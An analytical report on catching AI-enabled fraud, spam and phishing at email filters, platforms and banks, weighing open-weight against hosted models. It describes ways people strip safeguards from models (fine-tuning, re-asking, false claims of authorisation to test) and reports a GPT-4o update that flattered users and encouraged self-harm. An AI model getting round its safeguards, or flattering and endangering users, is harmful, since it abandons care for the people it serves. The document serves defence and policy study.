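# Catching AI-enabled fraud, spam and influence operations at platforms, email providers and payment networks instead of at the model

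## What a model provider can see, and what is lost when the model runs locally

Downstream detection of AI misuse means finding and stopping fraud, spam and covert propaganda at the services that carry messages or move money, regardless of what software wrote the text. Email providers, social platforms, banks and card networks did this long before language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could write a convincing letter. It matters more now because the companies that make language models can monitor only some of the people who use them.

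Whether a company can see how its model is used depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Claude, GPT and Gemini are mostly offered this way. An open-weight model's developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and alter them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because most such releases leave out the training data or the full code. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, namely the Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen families.

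Many people use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, and that company can monitor its customers much as any other provider can. No provider can monitor people who run the model on their own machines. The largest models need specialised hardware for this, but small ones run on a personal device. People have good reasons to run a model locally. Nobody else can change or withdraw it, the only running cost is computing, and the data stays on site, a form of privacy that a hospital and a fraudster may both value.

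### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, reports an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026 and of six to seven months for computer intrusion skills in October. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Such a spread is expected because these bodies tested different skills on different models.

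These gaps offer little protection against fraud, because a scam letter does not need the best model. The original GPT-4 of March 2023, which could already write fluent letters in many languages, scores about 126 on Epoch AI's capability index; Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model of April 2026, scores about 152. Fraudsters do not need a data centre either, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) treats the lag as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare, but that time has already passed for people who protect pensioners from fraudulent letters.

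### How a provider watches a hosted model

Generation-time monitoring is the set of checks a provider runs while people use its hosted model. The first checks apply to individual requests. Before the model answers, the prompt can go through a classifier, a smaller program trained on labelled examples to score text for some kind of harm. Another classifier can score the answer as the model produces it. If a score is high enough, the provider blocks the exchange. If it is middling, the provider may let the answer through and flag the account for review.

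A single request often doesn't show whether the customer is committing fraud. An honest broker might well ask for a Polish translation of "your deposit has grown by 12 per cent". So the provider also looks at everything an account has done over weeks or months. Forty invented advisers who all work for the same invented firm, or repeated questions about how to calm a customer whose bank has warned her, look much more suspicious than one translation. The provider can also use what it knows about the account holder, such as a payment card, an email address and the network the requests come from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists customer identity checks, misuse monitoring and enforcement of usage rules among the things that central control of a model makes possible.

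When the reviewers conclude that an account belongs to a fraudster, the provider can ban it, along with other accounts that share its payment card or patterns of use. The provider can also use the case to improve its classifiers and warn other companies, for example by giving a messaging service the phone numbers or web addresses that appeared in the prompts. OpenAI has found and banned scam networks using ChatGPT, some of them in Cambodia.

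The provider can also change the model for everybody, or switch it off. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

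### Why the checks do not survive a download

Each of these checks depends on text passing through the provider's computers. When the model runs on the user's own machine, the provider receives no text and has no account to review or ban.

A developer can publish filters together with the weights, but each filter is a separate program that the surrounding software runs before or after the model. A user can delete the call to the filter, and the model will work as before. Casper and colleagues call this trivial for anyone who has the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same point, but adds that bundled filters still have some use because they guard against accidents, stop unsophisticated users, and give honest businesses safeguards to build into products.

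Refusals are a little harder to remove, because the developer has trained them into the weights. The user has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. According to the institute, a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current protections. Most fraudsters don't even need to do that, because other people have already made thousands of text models with the safeguards removed. Sometimes the model doesn't need to be altered at all. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again, a few times at most, and it complied.

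Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, is a more lasting protection. The institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues report that the method works for whole fields of science and fails for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the willingness to help with harmful requests. It therefore seems poorly suited to preventing fraud, because a false letter from a bank draws on the same skills as a real one, and it is hard to see what a developer could leave out.

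No one can recall a model once it has been published. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back, with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering gpt-oss-120b, but it could not withdraw the copies people already had. Licence terms have also done little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military projects, which the licence expressly forbade.

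### How governments treat open weights

In the voluntary code of practice that accompanies its AI Act, the European Union accepts that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. It asks them to build in safeguards before release, provide clear documentation and warn those who build on the model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models and mainly address matters such as content control and intellectual property.

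President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. The resulting framework is voluntary, and the White House has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told AI companies the same week that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Fortune (2026) observed that excluding open models exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

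MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion of open models from the review partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology firms. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter Nvidia published, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues against prohibition because defenders need capable models too. MacCarthy also opposes a general ban, but wants open models to face the same review as closed ones, with a ban on those that fail. To the objection that users would remove the safeguards anyway, MacCarthy replies that people can also remove them from closed models, and that a US ban could reach the download sites and cloud companies through which most people get the weights.

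That reply has some force for careless or casual users, but less for a fraudster who already has a copy of the model. A review before release, however strict, might keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not show what people are doing with the models already out. Political momentum in Washington also seems to be against restrictions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

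### One scam, seen from three places

Suppose a man sells bonds in a solar farm that does not exist. He has 5,000 phone numbers and a language model, which writes his brochure, his opening messages and six weeks of replies in the voice of an adviser named Claire. A retired teacher sends £500 as a trial. Claire sends her a statement showing a large profit, and she sends £18,000 more. The money goes into an account whose owner has lent it out for a fee, and by evening it is at a cryptocurrency exchange.

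| Step | Provider of a hosted model | Messaging service | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the brochure and inventing Claire | The instructions in full, including a request to hint at a regulator's approval | Nothing | Nothing |
| Opening messages to 5,000 numbers | Requests for many versions of one greeting | A new account that writes to thousands of strangers; if the service encrypts messages end to end, no text unless a recipient reports it | Nothing |
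| Six weeks of conversation | The teacher's messages, pasted in, with requests for a warm answer | A long chat between two people, much like any other | Nothing |
| The £500 trial | A request for a false statement of profits | The same chat | A small payment to a new payee |
| The £18,000 payment | "She says her bank has warned her. What do I write?" | The same chat | At her bank, a sum far out of her usual range; at the receiving bank, an account that fills and empties in a day |

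If the man runs the model on his own computer, the provider sees nothing, while the messaging service and the banks see exactly what they did before. The argument for placing defences outside the model starts from this fact. But the provider would have had information that the others lack. The man told the model what he was doing, which he would be unlikely to tell the bank. The provider could also have known weeks before any money moved, when the messaging service had only a burst of messages to go on and the banks had nothing.

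The provider could have missed him, too. He might have used one company's model for the brochure and another's for the replies, or asked only for things that an honest adviser might ask for. He might have returned under a new name after a ban. Hosted models can also be jailbroken with prompts worded to get around their refusals. Both checks are imperfect, so comparing them takes some arithmetic.

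### Catch rates and false positives

Suppose 10,000 messages pass through a filter and 100 of them are scams. The filter flags 90 of the 100, so its catch rate is 90 per cent. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 honest messages, so its false positive rate is 1 per cent. Slightly fewer than half of the 189 flagged messages are scams.

If scams are rarer, at 10 in 10,000, the same filter catches 9 and wrongly flags about 100, so eleven flags in twelve are mistakes. Whether a filter is usable therefore depends on how rare scams are and how much harm a mistake does, as well as on its catch rate. An email provider that puts a newsletter in the spam folder does little damage, while a bank that freezes someone's house deposit on the day of purchase does a lot. Either can catch more scams by flagging at a lower score, but will also get more false positives.

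The same arithmetic shows how losing the provider's check might affect the number of successful scams. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the provider would stop 50 of 100 scams and the downstream services, working alone, would stop 80. Without the provider, 20 get through. The number that get through with it depends on how much the two checks overlap. If the provider stops only scams that the downstream services would have stopped anyway, 20 still get through, and losing its check makes no difference. If it stops all 20 that they miss, none get through. If the two checks err independently, 10 get through, so losing the provider's check doubles the number of successful scams. To make up for that, the downstream services would have to raise their catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent, which could delay more legitimate messages and payments. If a kind of misuse passes through no service that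 is looking for it, everything the provider would have stopped gets through.

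## The argument for catching misuse outside the model

Losing the provider's check would matter little if the check couldn't stop much misuse anyway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued roughly this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They say that whether a model's output does harm depends mostly on the setting in which someone uses it. With a few exceptions, then, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining it alone, and changing the model alone is unlikely to make it safe.

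### A phishing email is an ordinary email

Their main example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person from public information. But the text of such an email may say only that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as ordinary work emails often do. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the person requesting the email need not show the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all, even for legitimate users such as marketing departments.

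Even a model whose safeguards never failed would comply with the request for an email about a deadline, because the request breaks no rule. This argument differs from the common complaint that safeguards are easy to break, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that developers may one day fix jailbreaks. If the safeguards would not have stopped the request, a fraudster gains nothing by removing them from a downloaded copy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there "might not be a big difference" in safety between open and closed release.

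They find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may work better than lying. They cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false material did. A student's homework question looks like anyone else's. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask is general biology, and the harder obstacles are in the laboratory.

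So they want defences at what they call attack surfaces, the places where attackers put a model's output to use. Against phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which have improved over about two decades and apply equally to emails written by people and by models. Unlike the model, an email provider can follow the link in a message and check how many other people received the same message.

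Phishing suits the argument unusually well, though, because the malicious part is a separate object that somebody can inspect. Many frauds have no such object. The man selling the retired teacher bonds in a nonexistent solar farm sent her no infected file, and his messages read much like an honest adviser's. The messaging service lacked the context to recognise the fraud, just as the model might have. The argument therefore requires some intermediary to have the information the model lacks, and whether one does varies from one kind of misuse to another.

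The provider may also be able to get the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers verify users by confirming their institutional affiliation or checking their identity as a bank would. A verified researcher might then get an answer that the model withholds from a stranger. The alternative is to guess a user's purpose from the prompt, and an adversary can easily invent one. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who met little resistance from two hosted models once he told them he had permission to test his targets. Verification seems more promising for laboratory questions than for fraud, because no credential identifies people who write honest emails. It also does nothing about someone who runs the model on their own computer.

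### Where checks on the model still help

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that closed models have a notable potential advantage, because the provider can look through past queries and identify malicious use. They think this is far easier than building good refusals, since a reviewer can judge a whole account and may have an attack to work back from, such as a propaganda campaign whose posts came from the model. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people. In 2024 they had no reliable evidence of how well any of this worked, because developers published little about it. The exception they mention is a post about how Microsoft and OpenAI had disrupted hacking groups that used language models. They wanted anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

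That concession is significant because the premise about missing context applies to a model answering a single request, while the provider's reviewers can read six weeks of requests. The phishing example shows that refusals are a poor defence against phishing, but not that account monitoring is, and the provider can't monitor accounts when the model runs on the user's own machine.

The essay also makes exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used. The clear case is sexual images of children, which the two authors want developers to train models to refuse to produce. They put reproducing memorised copyrighted text in the same category. At first they also included sexual images of adults made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured has agreed. They corrected the essay and added that many developers refuse all requests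 for nudes anyway. They consider that a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify.

The correction suggests a better test than the essay's title does, which is how much legitimate use a developer would have to give up to refuse the whole category. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) makes a similar argument in reply. O'Keefe agrees with the essay on a number of important points and disagrees on others. In O'Keefe's view, some safety measures belong in the model, and others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place takes skill, and O'Keefe thinks it is unhelpful to make blanket statements that rule out either place.

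The two positions are closer than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences must "primarily" be outside the model, and they list exceptions. The remaining dispute is over how many harms are like child abuse material and how many are like email. Fraud is mostly like email. O'Keefe's point also has less practical force for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a user may remove even the right safeguard.

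The essay's last concession is that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Since any picture or video could now come from a model, a realistic image no longer proves much, and everybody has to learn to judge online material differently. The authors expect dozens of such adaptations. They think developers should bear some of the burden, since developers take the profits, but see no legal tool that would make them do so. In the case of fraud, banks have to pay staff to review flagged payments, and customers have to wait while a bank decides whether to release their own money.

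### Judging a model by what it adds

If defences outside the model already handle much of a threat, one more model may make little difference. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a procedure for estimating marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Its 25 authors include Narayanan and a few people who worked for companies that publish or distribute open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

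The procedure has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that would exist without open models and the defences already in place against it. For spear phishing, these defences include the filters in email services and operating systems. Next, the analyst examines the evidence on what open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and writes down the assumptions behind the answer.

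Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, for instance, did not cover existing defences. The incomplete studies cannot show by themselves that open models have increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that the gaps do not make the studies wrong.

The result can depend on what an open model is compared with. It might add a lot to what a fraudster could do with a search engine, but almost nothing to what they could do with a jailbroken hosted model. The paper therefore warns against assuming that closed models are safe when comparing open models with them.

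They also worked through two cases themselves and reached different verdicts. One was automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to search other software for exploitable flaws. They rated the marginal risk of open models here as low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and attackers had long had other tools for this purpose. Monitoring a hosted model would not help much, because security staff also look for flaws and a provider would struggle to tell them from attackers. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems.

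The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent, where they judged the marginal risk considerable. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the result, which others can then use without technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the models spreading, and looked instead to restricting the distribution of specially tailored models and of the images. Their remedy was therefore mostly downstream, even though the open model clearly made things worse in this case.

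The low rating for vulnerability detection rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. These assumptions now look weaker. Uren reports that open-weight models are helping expert users search for flaws faster. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) finds that computer security currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. An assessment of low marginal risk can be out of date in two years, when the model's weights will still be available.

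According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had emerged by January 2025 that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing technology. OpenAI used this approach before releasing its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about a problem after release. OpenAI compared its models with closed models and with three open-weight Chinese ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that OpenAI first fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than the alternatives. They call this a moving target, set by the company's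 own rules without outside oversight.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why a moving baseline is a problem. If each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can grow without limit, and nobody can withdraw open weights once it has grown too far. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before. Fifteen releases that each added the full 5 per cent would roughly double the risk, though each would look harmless by itself. The regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any open model could do the task in question.

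The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) endorses assessing marginal risk but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections further. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

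### The case in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made the argument part of a wider view of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. In November 2026 they set out their current position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond training models to behave well and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They favour a broad mix of defences. They think resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand misuse and failures, is the most neglected of these and has to become central.

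This is closer to O'Keefe's position than the 2024 paper's title was. By calling the defence neglected, its advocates also admit that nobody can rely on it yet. Their argument has always been about where defences should be, not whether they already exist there or work.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It says controls on models cannot be enough because they get harder to maintain as smaller and smaller groups become able to train advanced systems, they sometimes fail, and they block good uses along with bad ones. It then sorts the alternatives by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a dangerous use less likely even after the capability has spread, defence blocks or reduces the first harm once someone attempts that use, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For fraud, a rule that makes it hard to open a hundred bank accounts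 under false names would be avoidance, a spam filter would be defence, and a refund would be remedy. Detecting misuse at platforms, email providers and payment networks is mostly defence.

Several others reach the same conclusion because they see no way to control open weights. Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and wants governments to focus on securing computer systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds societal resilience as a fourth area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, and notes that many misuse incidents involve open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues favor combining better safeguards in the model, more resilient societies and common standards for release over relying on any one of them.

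Rescorla agrees that policy has to focus on the downstream effects of misuse, but points out that much malicious AI-generated content cannot be reliably detected. Some detection is possible for child abuse images, but even there it is imperfect. For disinformation, Rescorla suggests helping legitimate publishers to prove where their material comes from. Unreliable detection is a less serious problem for a service that looks at behaviour as well as content. If a bank can recognise the account the money is going to, for example, it does not need to know whether a model wrote the letter that persuaded its customer.

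### Five conditions

Downstream detection can replace the provider's monitoring, rather than just add to it, only if the harm meets five conditions. These conditions are inferred from the essay and the objections to it; Narayanan and Kapoor do not list them.

1. The attack has to pass through an intermediary. A phishing email has to reach an inbox, and the proceeds of a fraud usually have to go through a bank, a card network or a cryptocurrency exchange. A stalker who uses a model to work out where someone lives may never send anything through a service that could intervene.

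2. The intermediary has to receive a signal that distinguishes the attack from normal traffic. A link to a false login page is a good signal, and friendly text is a poor one. The signal can also be a pattern of behaviour, like the bond seller's burst of messages to strangers.

3. The signal has to come in time. A spam filter acts before anyone has read the message. A platform that removes a false story after the election has acted too late for that election, though it may have stopped the same people from trying again at the next one.

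4. The intermediary has to have a reason to act on what it finds. A bank that must refund its customers has one. A platform that earns money from a fraudulent advertisement has a reason to look away, unless the law or its reputation gives it a stronger reason not to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each party tends to invest too little in it.

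5. People have to be able to live with the misses. Every filter lets something through. If that is a few thousand unwanted emails, their recipients delete them or, at worst, some lose money. If it is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, one miss may be too many.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete research on whether resilience measures work against harms from AI, and drew its examples from older threats that did not involve AI. Spam and payment fraud also existed before language models, so earlier evidence on defending against them is at least directly relevant.

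### How many attempts get through

A simple formula shows how the conditions interact. Let N be the number of attempts. Let p be the share of them that pass through an intermediary, d the share of those that the intermediary detects in time, and a the share of the detected attempts on which it acts. Then

attempts that get through = N × (1 − p·d·a).

The product p·d·a is the share of all attempts that someone stops. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how this share changes.

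| Attempts (N) | Pass an intermediary (p) | Detected in time (d) | Acted on (a) | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 505,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 500,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1 | 208,000 |

If attackers make a million attempts, and all of them pass through an intermediary that detects 99 per cent and blocks every one it detects, 10,000 get through. If cheap text lets attackers try ten times as often, the intermediary has to detect 99.9 per cent to keep the number at 10,000. That means cutting its miss rate tenfold, from one attempt in a hundred to one in a thousand.

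Losing the provider's monitoring increases N. If the provider had been stopping half of all attempts, independently of whether the intermediary would have caught them, twice as many now reach the intermediary. An intermediary that detected 99 per cent must then detect 99.5 per cent to let through the same number.

An intermediary's willingness to act can matter far more than better detection. If the intermediary in the first example acts on only half of what it detects, 505,000 of the original million attempts get through. Improving its detection from 99 to 99.9 per cent would stop another 4,500, while acting on everything it detects would stop another 495,000. The share of attempts that go through an intermediary also limits how many can be stopped. If a fifth bypass every intermediary, at least 200,000 in a million get through, however good the detection is.

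Some attacks pass through more than one service, which gives more than one chance to stop them. If a messaging service stops 30 per cent of a certain kind of scam and the banks stop 60 per cent of what reaches them, 28 per cent get through (0.7 × 0.4). The banks may stop a smaller share, however, if the scams the messaging service missed are also the hardest to recognise at the payment.

The formula gives every attempt equal weight, which is reasonable for spam but much less so for rare disasters. Suppose that ten groups try to cause a catastrophe and that downstream defences stop 90 per cent of such attempts. On average, one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 65 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require defences that stop about 99.5 per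 cent of attempts.

Independence is a strong assumption, because ten groups might use the same method. In the extreme case, the defences either detect the method and stop all ten groups or miss it and stop none. The chance of any catastrophe then falls to 10 per cent, but that is a 10 per cent chance of ten catastrophes.

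## Email filters against AI-written spam and phishing

Spam and phishing should be the easiest test for defences outside the model, because almost every email passes through a company that filters it, the company may lose customers if it filters badly, and most of its mistakes do little harm. Whether a filter can still catch bad messages when a model writes them depends on what the filter examines.

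### What a filter looks at

A filter combines many signals into a score. Depending on the score, it delivers the message, moves it to the spam folder or rejects it.

Anyone can type a bank's address into the "from" line of an email, so the receiving server checks whether the message came from the bank's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Under a standard called SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key the owner has published. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for a domain that matches the one in the "from" line, and lets the owner specify what should happen to mail that fails.

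Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but fraudsters own domains too. Providers therefore track how each domain and server has behaved, and give heavy weight to recipients' complaints. According to Leave Me Alone, a company that sells inbox software, Google advises bulk senders to keep complaints below 0.1 per cent of their mail and to avoid reaching 0.3 per cent. Filters also block domains that send too much, so phishers have to keep buying new ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that this costs roughly one cent per email.

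The filter also examines links and attachments. Gmail checks links with Safe Browsing, a Google service that identifies dangerous web pages. Google Cloud says Chrome, Search and Android also use the service, so a fake login page found through one product can then be flagged in the others.

Similarity to earlier spam is another strong signal, because spammers have traditionally sent the same text to millions of people. Once enough recipients have reported a message, the filter can block the remaining copies. While preparing the 2024 version of their study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues took ordinary spam from their own inboxes for a control group, but many email programs blocked it, often because people had already reported its text or links.

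Finally, a text classifier scores the wording. Older classifiers learned which words and phrases were common in spam, and spammers responded with deliberate misspellings. Google built a tool called RETVec to recognise misspelled words. Clean Email's *Traditional Anti‑Spam Filters in the Era of AI Spam* cites Google's figures that, with RETVec, Gmail detected 38 per cent more spam and made 19.4 per cent fewer false positives.

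An email provider can take time to decide whether a message is malicious. Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) describes a Google system that holds back suspicious messages while it runs further checks. Microsoft can remove a delivered message from inboxes once it learns that the message is malicious.

### What changes when a model writes every message

A language model can give each of a million recipients a different text at almost no cost. That affects the five signals very unequally.

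| Signal | What the filter checks | Effect of rewriting every message |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Whether the message came from the domain it names | None |
| Reputation | How the domain and server have behaved before | None, though a new domain has no record |
| Links and attachments | Whether the page or file is malicious | None on the page itself; lists of known files lose value if every copy differs |
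| Similarity | Whether people have reported the same text | Much weaker |
| Wording | Whether the text resembles known spam | Weaker where the filter relied on bad grammar or stock phrases |

Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that security teams see thousands of indicators that never recur, including attached files that do the same thing but look different to a filter comparing them with a list. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2026) cites a study in which rewording by a language model substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter and two other widely used ones. In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Opara and colleagues tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Heiding and colleagues cite that work as showing that such emails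 can get past the major providers, though 63 emails are too few to show how often.

The signals that filters can still use mostly concern the sender and the link, and some attacks have no link. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or a confidential document, often by conversation alone. Help Net Security reports that conversational attacks made up 18 per cent of malicious emails identified in 2025. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026. According to SC Media, 82 to 84 per cent of the emails were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?"

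No text classifier could safely block that question, because honest colleagues ask it all day, and nobody needs a language model to write it. The model becomes useful after the victim answers, when the fraudster has to keep up the conversation in good English. By then the recipient has willingly joined the email thread being filtered, and the next real check may be at the bank, when the victim tries to pay.

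### Half of the spam that filters catch

Wei Hao and colleagues from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks measured how much malicious email is written by AI, and presented the work at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) summarises the study. The team analysed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that Barracuda had detected.

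Spam isn't labelled with the model that wrote it, and detectors of machine-written text make mistakes. To measure how often three detectors wrongly flagged human writing, the researchers ran them on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. The share that each detector flagged as machine-written was its false positive rate. The researchers also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves, and then ran the detectors on all the emails sent after the release.

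A line of algebra shows why this method can give a minimum. Let a be the share of old, human-written emails that the detector wrongly flags, t the share of machine-written emails that it correctly flags, and f the share of a later month's emails that it flags. If the true machine-written share that month is s, then

f = s·t + (1 − s)·a, and so s = (f − a) / (t − a).

Nobody knows exactly what share of machine-written emails the detector catches (t), because nobody knows every model and prompt that spammers use. But t cannot exceed 1, so the machine-written share of all emails (s) is at least (f − a) / (1 − a), where f is the share of all emails that the detector flags and a is the share of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. To take invented figures, if a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of old emails and flags 51.5 per cent of a later month's, at least 51 per cent of that month's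 emails would be machine-written. This assumes that people still write the way they did before ChatGPT. If human spammers now write more formally, the detector will mistake more of their emails for machine-written ones.

Using the most precise of the three detectors, the team estimated that models wrote at least about 51 per cent of the spam in April 2025, and about 14 per cent of the business email compromise. The second figure may be lower because those attacks need little text. The machine-written emails were more formal than human ones and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of a single message. Barracuda concludes that attackers have kept their old tactics and mainly use models to polish their emails and perhaps their English.

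Barracuda had detected every email in the corpus, so the 51 per cent figure shows that filters catch a great deal of AI-written spam. It does not measure how much they miss, although news coverage presented it as a warning about inboxes.

The AI-written share of caught spam does not by itself show how much of the spam that reaches people is AI-written, because a filter may catch AI-written and human-written spam at different rates. Suppose 51 per cent of caught spam is AI-written. If the filter catches 90 per cent of both kinds, 51 per cent of the spam that reaches people is also AI-written. If it catches 90 per cent of human-written spam but only 60 per cent of AI-written spam, then AI-written messages make up about 61 per cent of all spam and 86 per cent of the spam that reaches people.

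Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that the better writing makes spam harder to detect. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a sample of delivered mail. Asaf Cidon, a professor on the project, was less worried and thought there were still effective ways to counter these emails as long as they remained text and did not add more complex kinds of deception.

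### A phishing campaign on one graphics card

In a large field experiment on targeted phishing, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its regular security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, USENIX Security 2026). They assumed an attacker who avoids services such as ChatGPT to stay secret, so they wrote the tailored emails using only models running on their own hardware, where no model provider could see them.

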